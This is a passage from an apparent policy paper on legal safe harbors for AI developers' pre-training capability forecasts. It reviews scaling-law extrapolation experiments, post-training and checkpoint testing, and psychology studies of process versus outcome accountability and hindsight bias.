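Suppose that, after a miss, the regulator overcomes the presumption 30% of the time against a developer that skipped the check and 5% of the time against one that did it. The expected fine is then $3 million without the check and about $0.4 million with it. The check saves the developer well more than it costs, and the procedure remains almost as attractive as under immunity. For the ten developers whose costs run from $2 million to $20 million, the four rules compare as follows.

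| Rule for a developer that followed the procedure | Most it would pay for the procedure | Does the extra check pay? | Developers that adopt | Expected misses among ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine for every miss | $6.5m | Yes | 3 | 2.55 |
| Full immunity | $15m | No | 7 | 2.30 |
| Half the fine | $10.25m | Yes | 5 | 2.25 |
| Presumption of reasonable care | $13.6m | Yes | 6 | 2.10 |

The presumption does best because it makes the developer's payment depend on whether it did the check, as Holmström's result implies it should. But this advantage depends entirely on whether the court can tell good forecasting from bad. If the regulator wins equally often against developers that did the check and developers that did not, it has to win at least 40% of the time before doing the check is worthwhile for the developer, and at that rate the presumption offers little certainty. The people deciding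 the case will also already know that the model turned out to be dangerous, so even a careful forecast may look careless to them.

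## Experiments on forecasting from smaller runs and checkpoints

A court can tell good forecasting from bad, and a certifier can write a procedure, only if somebody knows how to forecast well. Evidence on this comes mostly from experiments in which researchers train small models, predict how larger ones will perform, and compare the predictions with the results. On ordinary benchmarks and over short extrapolations, the best predictions are off by about two points on average. Most of the experiments stop before post-training, and none of those described here tests forecasts of a model's skill at cyberattacks or weapons design.

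### How an extrapolation works

A scaling-law extrapolation usually starts from a model's loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. Lower is better. The most widely used formula is

L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

Here L is the loss, N is the number of parameters (the model's weights), and D is the number of tokens in the training data. E is the irreducible loss, which would remain even with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, because text is partly unpredictable. A, B, a and b are positive constants that researchers estimate from small runs. The second term is the loss due to the model's limited size, and the third is due to limited data.

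The full forecast takes five steps:

1. Train small models of several sizes and record each one's loss and test score.
2. Find the values of E, A, B, a and b that best match the recorded losses.
3. Fit a second curve that converts loss into a test score.
4. Put the planned N and D into the first formula, and the resulting loss into the second.
5. Check the method on a run that is larger than any used in the fit but smaller than the planned one.

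The second curve is often S-shaped, for example

S = c + (1 − c)/(1 + e^(k(L − L₀)))

where S is the score, c is the score from guessing, L₀ is the loss at which a model is halfway between guessing and a perfect score, and k sets how steep the curve is.

Suppose E is 1.7 and both exponents are 1/3. For a model with 1 billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens, limited size adds 0.4 to the loss and limited data adds 0.2, so the loss is 2.3. Multiplying both N and D by 8 halves these two terms, which lowers the loss to 2.0. Training compute is roughly 6ND, so this takes 64 times as much compute. Another 64-fold increase lowers the loss to 1.85.

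But a different curve, with E at 1.5, also goes through 2.3 and 2.0. Between those two points the curves differ by less than 0.01, so hardly any small run would have shown which one was right. At the third point, the second curve gives 1.81 instead of 1.85. If the score curve is steep there (k = 10, L₀ = 1.85, and no points for guessing), the forecast is 50% from the first curve and 59% from the second.

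In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) found this problem in real models. They estimated the law several times from separate samples of 128 runs, with models of 4 to 34 million parameters. The curves agreed near the data, but the estimates of E varied widely, and an extrapolation depends on E if it goes far enough. They also compared post-norm with a rival design that differs in where the model rescales its internal numbers. Post-norm eventually won if they assumed each design had its own E, but its rival stayed ahead if they assumed both had the same E. They could not tell from the small runs which assumption was correct.

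### Fitting scores to compute directly

The second route leaves out loss altogether. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, propose the formula

−log Q = A/Cᵅ

where Q is the test score, C is training compute, and A and α are constants fitted separately for each test (this A has nothing to do with the A in the loss formula). The formula applies to models trained with a fixed number of tokens per parameter, in their case 20. On a multiple-choice test, they first rescale the scores so that guessing counts as zero. A score of 70% on a test with four options becomes (0.70 − 0.25)/(1 − 0.25), or 60%.

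This formula also produces an S-shaped curve. If α is 0.3, for example, a model that scores 10% would reach 32% with ten times the compute, 56% with a hundred times and 75% with a thousand times.

Krajewski and colleagues ran 130 experiments, training models with up to 17 billion parameters on up to 350 billion tokens, and tested them on twelve benchmarks. They fitted the curves to runs that used between 3 × 10¹⁸ and 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, then predicted the scores of held-out runs that used up to 6.7 times more compute than the largest fitted run. They compared their formula with a more flexible direct curve and with two versions of the two-step route.

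| Method | Mean error on the larger runs | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Direct, simple formula | 1.5 points | 1.0 |
| Direct, flexible curve | 2.0 points | 2.0 |
| Two steps, straight line from loss to score | 4.4 points | 3.4 |
| Two steps, S-shaped curve from loss to score | 4.7 points | 2.4 |

Their benchmark-by-benchmark results give a slightly higher average for the simple formula, 2.0 points, so the decimals are not very reliable. The gap between the direct and two-step methods is much larger than this discrepancy. Krajewski and colleagues attribute the gap to compounding, in which the second step magnifies errors from the first.

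A close fit to the small runs was a poor guide to accuracy. The flexible curve fit them better than the simple formula did, but predicted the larger runs slightly worse on average. Each curve predicted more accurately on six of the twelve benchmarks, and a certifier could not have known beforehand which one to approve for a given benchmark. This supports requiring several curves from every developer, as the previous section suggested.

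Errors on some tests were also much larger than the average. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the simple formula was off by 5.6 points and the flexible curve by 8.1. On the science test SciQ, both were off by about half a point. If a developer forecast a score of 46% and its safety duties began at 50%, an error of 5.6 points could put the actual score above the threshold.

Fixing the number of tokens per parameter is a real restriction, since developers often train small models on far more data than the usual ratio. A longer version of the formula handles this by separating model size from data:

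−log Q = A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

When Krajewski and colleagues held out the largest runs and those with the most tokens per parameter, this version had an average error of 1.8 points.

The test's main weakness is that it extrapolated only a short distance. The runs used for the fit spanned a 2,000-fold range of compute, and the predictions extended that range by only a factor of 6.7. The invented procedure in the previous section extrapolated much further, extending a hundredfold range of small runs by another factor of a hundred.

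In its 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI had claimed to forecast across a much larger gap in compute. Krajewski and colleagues describe how OpenAI fitted a power law to smaller models and predicted GPT-4's success rate on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, from runs with up to 1,000 times less compute. But the GPT-4 report also noted a task on which scores had fallen as models grew, until GPT-4 reversed the trend. A curve fitted to the smaller models would have wrongly predicted a further decline. One successful forecast on one kind of test is weak evidence about how often thousandfold extrapolations fail.

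A year later, the OLMo model ladder applied the two-step method to small models built for the purpose. It fit the results well on tests in which the model ranks a few given answers by probability. Krajewski and colleagues point out that it is unclear which loss to use in the middle step when a model has to write code or compose its own answer. A realistic test of cyberattack skill would require that kind of open-ended output.

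### Tests that do not follow a curve

Lourie and colleagues' later work reports that their 2025 paper found as few as 39% of tasks scale reliably. That seems to contradict Krajewski and colleagues' good results on all twelve benchmarks. Part of the difference is probably that Krajewski and colleagues controlled so much. For their main results, they used one architecture, one training recipe and one data mixture, and they chose popular benchmarks. They also excluded from the fit any run that scored less than 5 points above guessing, because low scores were too noisy. They think extrapolation is reliable only above a minimum amount of compute, which differs between benchmarks.

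That minimum could be a serious obstacle for dangerous skills. If the small models solve none of the 100 tasks in a cyberattack suite, each model's true success rate could still be almost 3%, and there is no trend to extrapolate. The developer could add easier tasks that small models sometimes solve, but it would then have to show that progress on the easy tasks predicts progress on the hard ones.

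A change in the training data can also make a forecast wrong. In *Capability Salience Vector*, Ge, Xing and colleagues (2025) trained two series of models with the same architecture and the same sources of text, code and mathematics, but mixed the sources in different proportions. With equal compute, the two series scored differently on tests such as HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most likely continuation of an everyday situation. Open models with the same loss also got different scores. So neither compute nor average loss determines a score unless the data stay the same.

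Ge and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the tokens that matter most for a given skill when averaging the loss. This brought their typical prediction error to around 3 points, even for models trained on different data mixtures. However, they learned the weights from the scores of dozens of existing models. A developer could do the same for a popular benchmark, but a new and partly secret test of bioweapons knowledge may have few scores to learn from.

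The simplest answer is to require the small runs to use the same data mixture as the main one. Otherwise, a developer could leave most of the security-related code out of its small runs and get a low forecast of cyber capability. When Krajewski and colleagues trained a series of models only on C4, a collection of web text, the models did no better than chance on code and mathematics.

The requirement is awkward to meet in real training runs because the mixture often changes partway. *ZGCM-1* (ZGCM Team, 2026) describes a 7-billion-parameter model for mathematics and web search whose training had two general stages and three later ones, each with its own mixture. A small run would have to go through all five stages in proportion. A developer that filed its forecast before deciding on the later mixtures would have to file a new forecast after deciding on them.

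### How well to tune the small runs

Before training a model, researchers choose settings called hyperparameters, such as the learning rate, which controls how much the weights change at each step. Bad settings raise the loss. Lourie and colleagues found that small models are especially sensitive to these settings, and that this sensitivity largely explains why small-scale forecasts have a reputation for being unreliable.

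Researchers fitted a loss law to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested it on one with 268 million. When they tried 4 combinations of settings at each size, no law was visible. With 64, the law appeared but extrapolated poorly, and only 256 gave an accurate forecast. Lowering the learning rate towards the end of each run, as developers normally do, cut the forecast's squared error on the test model by 98%. These models are tiny, and the experiment predicted only loss, not benchmark scores. But it shows that a procedure could specify the right number of runs and still produce a useless forecast if the developer tuned them badly.

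Trying 256 combinations at every size would be too expensive for a frontier developer. If the largest small run takes 1% of the main run's compute, 256 versions of it would take more than two and a half times the main run's compute. But larger models are easier to tune. The share of combinations that came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss rose from 7.9% for the smallest model to 28.1% at 134 million parameters. At those rates, a random search would need about 37 tries for a 95% chance of finding one for the smallest model and about 10 for the larger one. A sensible rule would require a thorough search at the smallest sizes, where runs take little compute, and a shorter one at the largest.

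Uneven tuning also gives a dishonest developer a way to lower its forecast while reporting every run. Lourie and colleagues show that errors at the two ends of the range affect an extrapolation more than errors in the middle. A developer that tunes its smallest models carefully and its largest ones badly flattens the curve. In the previous section's invented case of five runs, raising the smallest run's score by one point and lowering the largest's by one point would lower the forecast by about 2.4 points. The approved procedure therefore has to fix how many settings the developer tries at each size, or at least require the developer to record every setting it tries.

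Lourie and colleagues argue that a few widely separated sizes should be more informative than many close together. In their comparison of designs, they used two sizes to fit the law and a third to check it. Using only three keeps costs down, but two sizes cannot reveal a bend in the curve, so detecting one depends on the check against the third.

### What happens after the main run

Capability thresholds apply to the finished model, so a forecast has to include post-training. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, approached this from public results. They collected scores for about 7,000 model versions on six benchmarks and estimated, for each amount of pre-training compute (the compute of the main run), the score that only 2% of post-trained models exceed. This is closer to what a regulator needs than an average,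 because the concern is what skilled post-training could get out of a model. Their curve is

q = y₀ + H/(1 + e^(−(u + v·log₁₀C)))

where q is the attainable score, C is pre-training compute, y₀ is the lowest score on the curve, H is its height, and u and v set its position and steepness. At 10²⁴ FLOP, it gives 83% on a test of following instructions and 54% on the hardest level of MATH, a set of competition problems.

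Zhang and colleagues then fitted the curve to models from one period and checked it against models from the next. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of newer models below the curve stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98%. On MATH, too many newer models scored above it. They compared models only within the range of compute that both periods covered, so they tested whether the curve holds over time but not how far it extends to larger runs.

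An allowance for post-training can go out of date quickly, as the results for mathematics show. In a separate analysis by model size, the attainable MATH score of a 13-billion-parameter model rose from 3% at the start of the data to 94% at the end. On MMLU-Pro, a difficult exam of general knowledge, it rose from 15% to 52%. Some of these gains may have come from more or better training data for later models of the same size, rather than from post-training. Still, an allowance based on the early models would have been far too small, and one chosen for mathematics would not have suited general knowledge.

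Post-training can also help large models much more than small ones, which is what the invented developer in the previous section concealed. *EvoLM* (Qi, Nie and colleagues, 2025) reports a real example, from a study that trained more than 100 models through every stage, including reinforcement learning. After 80 billion tokens of pre-training and the full post-training, a 1-billion-parameter model scored 21.4% on mathematics problems and a 4-billion-parameter model scored 20.0%. With 160 billion tokens of pre-training, the smaller model scored only 22.5%, but the larger one scored 34.8%. A forecaster who had seen only the other three scores would have had no reason to expect the 34.8%.

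Performance follows a different curve in reinforcement learning. In Qi and colleagues' experiments, accuracy stopped improving after roughly 8 to 16 passes through the same 100,000 examples. With much larger sets of new examples, accuracy dropped sharply because the models had learned to write answers that exceeded the length limit. The experiments used models of at most 4 billion parameters and a single reinforcement-learning method, so gains may stop at a quite different point in frontier training.

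Khatri and others had more success with prediction in 2025, using a training recipe called ScaleRL. They fitted S-shaped curves to scores from the early part of a reinforcement learning run and used them to predict the rest of the run, up to 100,000 hours of chip time. But a developer needs a base model before it can fit such a curve, so the method could update a forecast late in development but could not supply the one that has to be on file before pre-training starts.

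The last source of error is how people use the model. Qi and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter model solved 27.8% of the problems when it gave one answer to each, 34.8% when it gave 16 and the most common one counted, and 58.4% when any correct answer among the 16 was enough. The model would exceed a 50% threshold only on the third measure, so the legal result would depend on which measure the regulator had chosen. The third may be the most realistic for cyberattacks, because an attacker can often try many times and see which attempt works.

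Repeated attempts do seem to be fairly predictable, at least for code. Krajewski and colleagues extended their direct formula to

log(−log Q) = log A + α·log C + β·log k + δ·log C·log k

where Q is now the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds and α, β and δ are fitted constants. The last term allows extra attempts to help more as training compute grows. On held-out HumanEval results with more compute or more attempts, the average error was 2.8 points.

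Tools are harder to include in a forecast. *ZGCM-1* attributes part of its model's ability to searching the web and running programs, and reports a score of 62.0% on a test that involves finding functions in compiled software. A curve based on tests without tools would have missed whatever the tools contributed. The procedure would have to require testing the small models with the same tools, which those models may be too weak to use.

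### Testing the unfinished model

Forecasts made before training can miss so much that developers need checkpoint tests to catch the errors, but these tests have problems too. Qi and colleagues trained models on 20 and 40 billion tokens and compared them with checkpoints taken at the same token counts during a 160-billion-token run. They gave every model and checkpoint the same brief fine-tuning before testing it on mathematics.

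| Model | Average on standard tests | Easiest MATH problems, best of 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Complete run, 20 billion tokens | 46.4% | 17.9% |
| Checkpoint at 20 billion | 46.1% | 11.4% |
| Complete run, 40 billion tokens | 49.4% | 18.0% |
| Checkpoint at 40 billion | 49.1% | 9.4% |

The checkpoints lagged because the longer run had not yet lowered its learning rate. On the standard tests, the difference was only 0.3 points, which a developer could easily have ignored. On mathematics at 40 billion tokens, the checkpoint scored about half as high as the complete run. These are small models with low scores, so the exact ratio may not carry over. The direction of the error is still a concern, because a checkpoint may score below a threshold that the model would exceed if the developer finished training that day.

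One remedy is to copy the checkpoint, lower the copy's learning rate as if the run were ending, fine-tune it briefly and then test it. This uses extra compute but does not change the main run. The ZGCM Team did the fine-tuning part, briefly training successive checkpoints on the same examples, and then ran a fixed set of tests.

On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, the score rose from 35.83% at the end of general pre-training to 74.12% at the end of mid-training, a later phase with more reasoning, instruction and tool-use data. Mid-training accounted for only about 13% of all the tokens used by then. The comparison is not quite fair, as *ZGCM-1* acknowledges, because the final checkpoint went through the fine-tuning examples three times and the earlier ones twice. The extra pass might explain some of the 38-point rise, but probably not most of it. The released model, after much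 longer fine-tuning, scored 97.1%.

The team also tested 54 checkpoints from general pre-training without fine-tuning. By about 2.5 trillion tokens, the model had made 92% of its eventual pre-training gain on MMLU, an exam of general knowledge. Its score on programming problems rose another 7 points between then and the end of that phase, at about 4.2 trillion tokens. A developer that tracked only MMLU would have thought the model had nearly stopped improving.

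The two kinds of test also gave different results at the end of general pre-training. The model scored about 60% on MMLU when tested directly and 44% after the brief fine-tuning. The two evaluations may have used different questions and settings, so the gap does not prove that fine-tuning lowered the score. But a developer free to choose between the tests could have reported either figure, so the procedure should specify one method or require the higher score.

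Checkpoint tests would be more useful if they gave warning before a dangerous ability appeared. In the preprint *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) tried to predict when a model learns induction, the ability to continue a pattern by finding where it occurred earlier in the text. Howe trained 30 very small models that differed only in their random starting point. An internal component that looks at the previous token reliably formed first, a median of 975 training steps before induction, or about 15% of the run. A rule based on the training loss ranked the runs equally well but gave only 50 steps' warning.

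Howe used half of the runs to calculate an interval for when induction would appear, and the interval was right for all 15 of the others. He then tested the same rule, unchanged, on two new kinds of run, where it was right in 10 of 10 runs and 9 of 10. It failed when he changed the learning rate or the amount of data in each step, which more than doubled the delay. A rule that predicted the delay as a proportion of training time worked better and passed a further test on five new runs. In an artificial language designed to make the original signal unreliable, it gave a false alarm in all ten runs where induction could not develop. Also requiring a simultaneous change in the model's behavior removed the false alarms.

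The testing is unusually strict, but the models had only two layers and learned made-up languages on a single graphics card. Howe says the results do not establish anything about frontier models. Researchers already knew which component comes before induction, but they know of no such component for most dangerous abilities. A frontier developer also trains each model once, so it has no set of 30 identical runs for calculating an interval, and no runs in which the ability could not develop. The preprint is a good example of how to test a warning signal, but no certifier could approve the signal itself for frontier use yet.

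### What an approved procedure would have to fix

The experiments are informative about some of the settings that a procedure needs and nearly silent about others.

| Setting | What the experiments support | Can they set it now? |
|---|---|---|
| Number and span of small runs | At least three widely separated sizes, with the most tuning at the smallest | Roughly |
| Training data for small runs | The same mixture and stages as the main run | Yes |
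| Longest extrapolation | About 7 times the largest small run's compute | For ordinary benchmarks only |
| Held-out check | A prediction for one larger run, filed before that run starts | Yes, except for the acceptable error |
| Post-training allowance | A separate one for each capability, updated often | No |
| Checkpoint schedule | Tests at every change of training stage, on a fine-tuned copy | Partly |
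| Width of the interval | Past errors at the same distance, plus the test's sampling error | Only with a record of past forecasts |

The limit on distance would be expensive. For a main run of 10²⁷ FLOP, the largest small run would have to use about 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 15% of the main run's compute. That run could also serve as the held-out check. The developer would fit its curves to runs of up to 2.2% of the main run, predict the result of the 15% run, then train it and compare. If the prediction was good enough, the developer would add the new result to the fit and forecast the main run, which is again about 7 times larger. Together, the small runs would use nearly 18% as much compute as the main run, before any tuning. A model trained with 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP might itself be above a capability threshold, so the developer would need a forecast for that run too.

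A regulator could let developers extrapolate further at lower cost, as in the invented case, but it would be relying almost entirely on GPT-4's coding forecast. As a compromise, it could allow the longer extrapolation if the developer accepts a wider interval and an earlier checkpoint test. The experiments do not show how much wider the interval should be.

Krajewski and colleagues report average errors without calibrated intervals, so their results do not directly show how wide an interval should be, even for short extrapolations. The usual formula for a fitted line's uncertainty does not help if the line has the wrong shape, as it probably did in the invented case. A better method is a backtest, which compares earlier forecasts with what happened. If the next forecast is like the previous ones, an interval that extends on each side by the largest of nine past errors will contain the result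 at least 90% of the time. Howe calculated his intervals in a similar way. But a frontier developer may take years to complete nine comparable runs, and by then it will have changed its methods. Counting nine tests of the same model as nine forecasts would not help much, because one mistake about the model could make all nine wrong.

The test itself adds uncertainty because the score depends partly on chance. With 50 tasks and a true success rate of 50%, the measured score falls within 12 points of the true rate about nine times out of ten. With 500 tasks, it falls within about 4 points equally often. A certifier can use ordinary statistics to decide how many tasks to require to keep this part of the interval narrow enough.

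The *ZGCM-1* results suggest that testing checkpoints at equal intervals of compute would be a mistake. A developer that tested after each quarter of the tokens would have had no test between the 75% mark and the finished model, and the big rise in mathematics performance came in the last 13%. The procedure should require a test before and after each change in the data or training method, and more frequent tests during the later stages. How many more depends on how fast a dangerous ability can appear in a large model, which can't be determined from a 7-billion-parameter model trained for mathematics.

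The post-training allowance is the largest gap. A certifier could require a developer to post-train its small models and measure the gain, but Qi and colleagues found that the gain can be much greater in a larger model. The certifier could instead use the best improvement seen in recent models, though the MATH scores show how quickly such a figure goes out of date. For now, the certifier would have to set the number by judgment, and a cautious number could be so large that almost every frontier run would count as above the threshold.

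The current evidence could therefore support a narrow protection for a developer that forecasts a base model's score on a well-studied kind of test, uses the same data and methods in its small runs as in the full run, and extrapolates by less than a factor of ten. A forecast that a finished model will lack a dangerous skill goes well beyond this evidence. If lawmakers want to protect such forecasts anyway, the protection should end at the first checkpoint test, which at least measures the actual model.

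## Experiments on people judged by procedure or by results

Even a good procedure may produce poor forecasts if developers care only about having followed it. Psychologists distinguish process accountability, where people answer for how they reached a judgment, from outcome accountability, where they answer for whether it was right. A safe harbor uses process accountability, unlike a fine for every wrong forecast. Judging people by process mostly worked better in early laboratory experiments, but in a ten-month experiment on real forecasting, people judged by their results were more accurate.

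### The forecasting tournament

*Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (Chang, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) describes that experiment, which ran inside a tournament sponsored by IARPA, a funder of research for the US intelligence agencies. Between August 2014 and June 2015, volunteers could answer up to 137 questions about world events, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile before June 2015. They gave probabilities, which they could revise until the question closed, and wrote explanations.

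The 1,850 volunteers took a 90-minute training course, which taught them, among other things, to look up how often similar events had happened before. Chang and colleagues then randomly assigned them to three groups. The outcome group was judged only on its accuracy, the process group only on the quality of its forecasting process, and the hybrid group on both equally.

Members of the process group received a monthly score out of 100. Half of it measured activity, such as how often they updated a forecast and how many links they cited. Chang and colleagues chose these activities because they had correlated with accuracy in the previous three years. For the other half, trained forecasters from outside the experiment rated the members' explanations. Chang and colleagues promised the process group that bad luck on a question would not hurt its scores, which is much the same promise that developers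 get from a safe harbor.

Accuracy was measured with the Brier score, which adds up squared errors and runs from 0 (perfect) to 2. Someone who gives 75% to the correct one of two possible answers scores 0.25² + 0.25², or 0.125. Always answering 50% scores 0.5.

| Group | Brier score of the group's average forecast | How often an explanation led a reader to change a forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 0.277 | 8.2% |
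| Hybrid | 0.297 | 9.9% |
| Process | 0.330 | 10.6% |

The outcome group scored the same as someone who always put 63% on the right answer to a question with two possible answers, compared with 59% for the process group. The gap is modest but very unlikely to be due to chance. It was less clear among individual forecasters, for whom the difference was significant on the Brier score but not on a second measure of error.

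Individuals in the process and outcome groups were about equally accurate on the early questions, and those in the outcome group were more accurate on the later ones. Chang and colleagues had thought the process group might do better at first, because guidelines protect beginners from common mistakes.

In all three groups, people who reported using the guidelines more were more accurate, so the guidelines themselves do not seem to explain why people whose scores depended on using them did worse. Perhaps a link that someone cites while researching a question is a better sign of effort than a link cited for points. Deliberate gaming can't explain much, because the volunteers did not know exactly which activities counted. AI developers would know, since the approved procedure would be public.

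Feedback could also explain part of the gap. The outcome group received accuracy scores whenever a question closed, about three times a month. The process group saw the answers but received its detailed accuracy scores only after the season. A regulator could avoid this problem by scoring every forecast promptly, even when the safe harbor excuses a wrong forecast. The process group also kept slightly fewer of its people, about 80% compared with 85% in the outcome group.

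Process accountability may still be much better than none. A separate group with no accountability scored 0.411, while a comparable group held accountable for outcomes scored 0.282. This comparison is weaker because the unaccountable forecasters had no training or feedback and, according to Chang and colleagues, were not randomly assigned to their group.

The process group's explanations were also the most persuasive. When readers changed a forecast after reading an explanation, the change improved it 85% of the time, whichever group the writer belonged to. This result supports requiring developers to keep and share written reasoning, since other people can learn from it. But a certifier should not treat a convincing explanation as evidence of accuracy, because the process group was also the least accurate of the three.

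### Laboratory tasks

The earlier experiments were usually single sessions on tasks with known answers. In one from 1996, Siegel-Jacobs and Yates had people judge the attitudes of others. According to de Langhe, in *Contingencies*, a 2011 doctoral thesis, the participants who answered for their process were more consistent and better calibrated than those who answered for outcomes. (Forecasters are well calibrated if, for example, the events they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time.)

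*The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (de Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga, 2011) reports three experiments on when this advantage holds. Students predicted the popularity of mobile phones from features such as color and shape, and learned the correct score after each guess. The process group expected to be interviewed about how they had made their predictions, while the outcome group expected to be evaluated on their accuracy.

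In the simpler version of the task, each feature added a fixed number of points to a phone's popularity. In the harder version, a feature's effect depended on which other features the phone had. For example, one feature raised popularity from 1 to 7 on a phone that had neither of the other two features, but lowered it from 7 to 1 on a phone that had both.

In the first experiment, with 131 students, the process group made smaller errors on the simple task, but the groups did not differ significantly on the hard one. The second, with 87 students, had the same result. On a scale from 0 to 10, the typical error on the simple task was 2.46 for the process group and 2.73 for the outcome group. The third experiment, with 86 students, used only a simple task, and the typical error was 1.38 for the process group and 1.71 for the outcome group.

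de Langhe explains the pattern by how people learn. Expecting to justify themselves leads people to work out a rule for each feature, which succeeds only if the effects add up. Remembering similar phones works on both tasks, but accountability did not change how much the students relied on memory.

Qi and colleagues found that what post-training adds can depend on the model's size and earlier training, so capability forecasting sometimes resembles the harder task. These experiments therefore support process accountability least for post-training, where forecasters most need help. Results from students guessing the popularity of phones are also only weak evidence about how AI companies would behave.

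Even the advantage on simple tasks is uncertain. In *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy, nor strategy use*, Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen tested the same idea by asking people to justify their judgments in randomly selected trials. They found no effect on accuracy or strategy use.

These experiments also differ from a safe harbor in that the students had to explain their reasoning but had no set procedure to follow. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, one of Chang's coauthors, told Beck (2017) that accountability helps when people do not know their audience's views, and that people who do know those views tend to conform to them. When a certifier publishes an approved procedure, developers know what it wants to see.

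### Mindless conformity and reckless deviation

When conditions keep changing, people can stick too closely to the rules or stray too far from them. In *Accountability Systems and Group Norms*, Patil, Tetlock and Mellers (2017) call these errors excessive conformity and excessive deviation, and test how prone people are to each under process and outcome accountability.

The risk of conformity is greater under process rules. Chang and colleagues, drawing partly on this work, argue that people held accountable for following well-defined guidelines tend to fall back on those guidelines because doing so takes little effort and gives them an excuse if the result is bad. They add that such people may be slow to notice when the guidelines stop working. The tournament did not test this explanation directly, since it measured accuracy and did not measure mindless conformity.

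Judging people by results can lead them to abandon a useful rule. In a 1986 experiment by Arkes and others, which de Langhe describes, participants guessed from three course grades whether a student had graduated with honors. The experimenters gave them a simple rule that was right 70% of the time. Participants who were paid and evaluated for accuracy abandoned the rule more often and did worse. Someone who goes against such a rule in a random 30% of cases is right only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3).

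Departing from the rule can also be the right choice. Chang and colleagues cite a 1999 flight-simulator experiment in which outcome accountability made pilots better at improvising when conditions changed. They suggest that process accountability may work best where standard practice is closely tied to good results. In AI, this condition holds fairly well for short extrapolations on ordinary benchmarks, but not for forecasts of what post-training will add.

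Members of the hybrid group were about as accurate individually as the outcome group's, and their explanations were almost as persuasive as the process group's. Of the legal rules considered earlier, a reduced fine for developers that followed the procedure is most like this arrangement. But Chang and colleagues tried only an equal mix of the two scores, so the experiment does not show how large the remaining fine should be.

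### Judging a precaution after the accident

A presumption of reasonable care works only if courts can recognize careful forecasting even when the forecast turns out to be wrong. One obstacle is hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome, once it has happened, as more predictable than it was. *Hindsight Bias and Tort Liability* distinguishes this from outcome bias, the tendency to assume that people who cause accidents have been careless. Both biases would make courts more likely to find fault with a developer who had forecast carefully.

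Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, played 76 Stanford students a half-hour recording about a drawbridge. The city could spend $100,000 a year to employ an operator through the winter, who would raise the bridge if the river threatened to flood. A flood would cost $1 million, so the operator was worth the money only if the yearly chance of a flood was above 10%.

Some students heard the evidence at a planning meeting, before any flood. Others heard almost the same evidence at a trial, after the city had decided against having the operator and a flood had followed. The judge told this second group to consider only what the city could have known when it decided.

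| Group | Students | Share in favor of the precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Before the flood | 25 | 24% would hire the operator |
| After the flood | 26 | 57.7% found the city liable for not hiring one |
| After the flood, with a warning about hindsight | 25 | 56.0% found the city liable |

Three quarters of the first group thought the operator unnecessary, yet most students in the other two groups found the city negligent for going without one. The warning, which asked students to imagine how events might have turned out differently, made almost no difference. The groups were small, so the percentages are rough. Professional training does not seem to remove the problem either. Palo Alto University's *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight* summarizes a study in which judges who knew the outcome found the harm more foreseeable and were more likely to find negligence.

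Some of the shift may be reasonable. If a juror thinks the yearly risk is equally likely to be 5% or 15%, a flood in the first winter makes 15% three times as likely as 5%. *Hindsight Evidence* argues that courts have not systematically considered when an outcome is evidence of how good a decision was. But the flood had not happened when the city decided, and the judge had told the students to disregard it.

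The experiment also cannot show which group judged the risk correctly. Kamin and Rachlinski acknowledge that people may underestimate dangers that have not yet happened. AI developers could easily make that mistake, since they save money by forecasting a low risk. A harsh judgment afterwards might partly correct it.

Still, these experiments are a good reason to fix the procedure in advance. Hindsight distorts judgments about whether a forecasting miss was foreseeable. It should have much less effect on whether people find that the developer trained five small models and filed the results before the main run, because that is a matter of fact.

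Hindsight can't influence a review that takes place before the outcome is known. Kamin and Rachlinski discuss a proposal to keep the outcome from jurors while they decide on negligence, but jurors in an ordinary lawsuit can usually guess that there was an accident. A certifier, however, can check a developer's forecasting records before the model is finished, when nobody knows yet whether the forecast was right.

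A fixed fine for every miss would also avoid hindsight bias, since no one would have to decide what was foreseeable. The evidence therefore counts against judging afterwards whether a developer took enough care, but it does not favor a safe harbor over a fixed fine.

### How far this applies to AI developers

The tournament's outcome accountability differed considerably from a fine for misses. Under the Brier score, where lower is better, a forecaster who believes an event is 30% likely gets the best expected score by answering 30%. That answer has an expected score of 0.42, compared with 0.50 for 10% or 50%. A fine for misses applies only to forecasts that are too low, so the tournament is better evidence for scoring developers on accuracy than for fining them.

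A frontier developer would also have much less practice than the volunteers, who had more than 130 questions and regular feedback. The outcome group's advantage grew over the season, so a company that trains one or two frontier models a year might never gain it, although it could practice by forecasting the results of smaller runs and checkpoint tests. *Accounting For The Situational Context Of Accountability* (2017), a dissertation that Tetlock supervised, reports that accountability generally did not improve judgments on highly random tasks and sometimes made them worse.

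The stakes in all these experiments were small. A bad score in the tournament meant a lower ranking, and Kamin and Rachlinski gave their students $5 or course credit. More importantly, nobody saved money by predicting that North Korea would not test a missile, whereas a developer can avoid expensive security by forecasting a weak model. The volunteers also had no control over the answer, but a developer could make a low forecast look right by testing the finished model badly. Even a system that judged only results would therefore need rules for the final test.

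Accountability had similar effects on the tournament's volunteers whether they worked alone or in teams, as about two thirds did. But a team of volunteers has no managers or shareholders, and workplaces can respond differently. *A Field Experiment Testing Whether Accountability Reduces Racial Gaps in Performance Evaluations* covered 3,266 managers at one company and found no evidence that an accountability measure closed those gaps. Evaluating employees is a different task from forecasting, and field studies are needed to find out how companies behave under approved forecasting methods.

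The forecasters in the experiments had no lawyers, and they shared their explanations with other forecasters who wanted help with their own predictions. A developer's explanation could become evidence in a $50 million case, so the developer's lawyers would probably review it first and remove the doubts that other forecasters would find most useful.

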